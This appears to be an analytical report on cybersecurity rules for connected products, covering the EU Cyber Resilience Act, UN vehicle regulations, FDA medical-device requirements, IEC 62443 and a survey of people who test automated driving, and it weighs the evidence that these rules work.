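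Suppliers write much of a car's software, but only the carmaker can hold the approval. Carmakers therefore have to identify the risks from suppliers and pass security requirements on to them, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Products will then need secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access and a way to receive security updates. The Act bans only known exploitable flaws, so it also requires manufacturers to keep testing their products. Manufacturers must set a support period that reflects how long people will use the product. A controller that lasts 15 years should therefore get well over five years of support, although the manufacturer may also consider competitors' support periods.

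Many manufacturers can assess their own products and declare that they comply with the Act. Stricter procedures apply to some important products, including operating systems and the software that runs virtual machines.

A new controller that opened a valve for anyone who sent the right message would almost certainly not meet the access requirement. But the design rules don't apply to products sold before December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them, and they exempt spare parts that replace identical components. Factories can therefore keep using insecure controllers for many years and replace broken ones with the same model.

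The Act also leaves out cars and medical devices, which have their own rules, as well as marine equipment and products made only for defence. It excludes products certified under EU aviation law, but it probably covers the delivery drone if the drone is sold without that certification.

The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reported that the online reporting system was running. According to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a manufacturer that learns attackers are using a flaw in its product has 24 hours to send a warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available.

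These duties also cover older products. If attackers exploit a flaw in a controller sold in 2015, the manufacturer must report it within a day of learning of the attack, but the Act doesn't require a patch. The final report is due only after a remedy is available, so if nobody produces one, the manufacturer never has to file it. A company that doesn't monitor its old products may not learn of attacks on them, and so may never have to report them.

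Many companies may not know about these duties. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey by OpenSSF and Linux Foundation Research in which 66 per cent of software producers were unfamiliar with the Act, up from the year before. Greenbone sells security products, so it benefits from alarm about the deadline. The survey covered software producers in general, and the share among makers of robots or controllers could be quite different.

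### Medical devices, industrial plants and a voluntary pledge

Section 524B took effect on 29 March 2023. 24x7's *FDA Updates Medical Device Cybersecurity Guidance* explains that it covers devices whose software can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The manufacturer must give the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) "reasonable assurance" of security, which is a weaker standard than proof.

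The text on FindLaw requires patches on a regular cycle for some flaws and as soon as possible for others. Hogan Lovells' *FDA finalizes cyber device select updates guidance* explains that the schedule depends on whether the flaw presents what the FDA calls an uncontrolled risk, which roughly means an unacceptable risk of harm to patients. A flaw that let a stranger change the dose from an insulin pump would need an urgent patch. This test is more useful than a general severity score because it accounts for what the machine does to people.

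Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) points out that the FDA's 2025 guidance doesn't address older devices whose outdated hardware or software nobody can patch.

IEC 62443 divides security work between manufacturers of industrial equipment and the plant owners who use it. Manufacturers follow one part of the standard when developing products and another when choosing security functions. Plant owners follow other parts, including guidance on patching. The standard also has the strength of an explicit attacker model. It defines four levels of protection by the attacker each should withstand, from someone who causes trouble by accident to a well-funded expert in industrial systems. Engineers then divide the plant into zones and control the connections between them, so the standard relies heavily on isolation.

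A certificate for a component doesn't show that a plant is secure. Most of the product families affected by the industrial flaws Forescout collected had some kind of security certificate.

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has tried persuasion instead. Its Secure by Design campaign began in 2023 and asks software makers to take responsibility for their customers' security. In May 2024, 68 companies signed a pledge to work towards seven goals within a year, such as using fewer default passwords and eliminating whole classes of flaw. The pledge is voluntary and carries no penalty. It covers business software and cloud services but not physical products, so a robot maker could sign it without promising anything about its robots. Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, two of the officials who led the campaign, left the agency in 2025.

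### Certified versions and urgent patches

A safety certificate is based on evidence about one version of a machine, and that evidence stays valid as long as the version doesn't change. But if someone finds a serious flaw in that version, leaving it unchanged leaves it open to attack. Exponent calls this the "patch velocity versus certification" dilemma.

Regulation 155 requires carmakers to deal with new threats, but also to notify the approval authority of any change that affects a vehicle's security performance. The authority can accept the change or order more tests. Morgan Lewis warns that a software change to a medical device may require a new application to the FDA. The FDA doesn't usually need to review changes made only to strengthen security, so the conflict between fixing vulnerabilities and getting changes approved is often less severe than manufacturers fear.

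Suppose the delivery drone needs 12 security patches a year, and checking the whole aircraft takes six weeks each time. Checking every patch separately would take 72 weeks a year, which is impossible with one test team. The company could combine the patches into four releases and cut the checking to 24 weeks, but some flaws would then wait more than four months for a repair.

Isolation is a better solution. If nine of the 12 patches affect only the camera software, and the barrier keeps that software from affecting the flight controls, the company might check each of those nine in a week. That would cut the total to 27 weeks without making any patch wait for the next release. Aircraft makers already use partitioned computers partly so that they can change one program without requalifying the others.

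This works only if the effects of the change stay on its side of the barrier. A new version of the landing model cannot alter the flight software's memory, but it can select a different landing place, and the flight software will fly the drone there. The company would still have to test how the whole drone behaves with the new model, or have a separate certified monitor check each landing place.

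The Cyber Resilience Act also helps by requiring manufacturers to issue security updates separately from new features where this is technically feasible. A patch that changes 20 lines is easier to check than a release that also redesigns the route planner, and a factory operator has less reason to postpone it. Some small changes still have wide effects, as seL4's developers found when they had to repair its proofs.

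Regulators have begun to approve the process of making changes as well as the product. UL Solutions' *UNECE Automotive Cybersecurity Compliance Requirements* describes how, under Regulation 156, an auditor checks the carmaker's system for managing updates, and identification numbers help the company track the software configuration of its vehicles. For some medical devices, the FDA can approve a plan for future changes in advance. Both approaches save time because the regulator doesn't start afresh with every patch, but the regulator has to trust tests it hasn't seen. They also work better for changes the manufacturer can predict, which seldom include fixes for urgent security flaws.

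### What people who test automated cars report

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, surveyed 100 people who test or study automated driving. They based their 107 questions on six hours of discussions with four professionals. Ten respondents came from the researchers' own contacts and took part in a pilot. To find the rest, the researchers sent 5,200 emails to addresses on the software site GitHub, received 206 replies and kept the 90 they judged complete and of high quality. Fifty-nine of the 100 respondents worked at research institutes.

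In this group, 54 per cent had carried out adversarial testing, and 27 per cent had tested sensors, where the main attacks are jamming and spoofing. Among those who used communication between vehicles and their surroundings, 36 per cent had evaluated its security, mostly in simulation. Security testing is therefore far from universal, even among specialists. The figures don't show how good the tests were or whether the attacks took account of the defences. They also don't give the share of cars tested, since several respondents could work on one car and others on none.

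Liao and colleagues then asked open questions about the shortcomings of current testing. Attacks came up in 26 per cent of the answers, and 84 per cent of the people who raised them were academics. The researchers conclude that industry worries less about attacks. One respondent complained that security gets too little attention, "maybe only until the accident happens".

The number of people behind these percentages is unclear. The paper gives 27 participants for this stage, but 26.03 per cent of 27 is not a whole number. It matches 19 out of 73, and the other percentages also fit a total of 73. If that was the total, 16 academics and three people from industry mentioned attacks, while 23 people from industry mentioned a lack of unusual driving situations to test. The contrast is large enough to suggest a real difference in priorities. But carmakers often have separate security teams, which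 a survey of people who test how vehicles drive would tend to miss. Three answers are also too few to show in much detail what industry wants.

People in industry described practical obstacles to adversarial training. It takes a great deal of computing power, and many said it could also make the system respond more slowly, which is unacceptable in a moving car. A defence that works in a research paper may therefore never be used in a vehicle.

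### Evidence of results

Regulation 155 has changed what companies sell. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan, an older design, in the European Union in 2024 because adapting it to the regulation would have cost too much, though it continued to sell the car elsewhere. This withdrawal doesn't establish that the cars still on sale in the European Union are harder to attack.

Comparing cars from before and after UN Regulation 155 could easily mislead. FCA put a security gateway in most of its vehicles from model year 2018, two years before the regulation was adopted, so cars were already improving for other reasons. Basu and Staron's records of automotive flaws end in September 2024, only two months after the regulation became mandatory for all new cars in the EU. Comparing Europe with the United States, which doesn't apply the regulation, is also difficult because many manufacturers sell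 similar designs in both places.

The Cyber Resilience Act's design rules are not yet in force, so it is too early to judge the Act. The European Commission must assess the reporting platform by September 2028 and the whole Act by December 2030. Manufacturers' reports will provide new information about attacks on connected products, but there are no earlier figures to compare them with. A rise in reports over the first few years may only mean that more manufacturers have learned about the duty to report.

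For now, the case for these rules rests mainly on arguments that their requirements are sensible, and there is no good evidence here that they have reduced attacks or injuries. A machine can also meet a requirement and still be exposed, as the router at the Polish wind farm was. A more direct test would be to have the same red team try to break into a set of approved cars and a set of similar cars designed before the regulation, and measure how long each took. Regulators could assess the continuing duties separately by comparing how quickly patches reached vehicles before and after the rules took effect.
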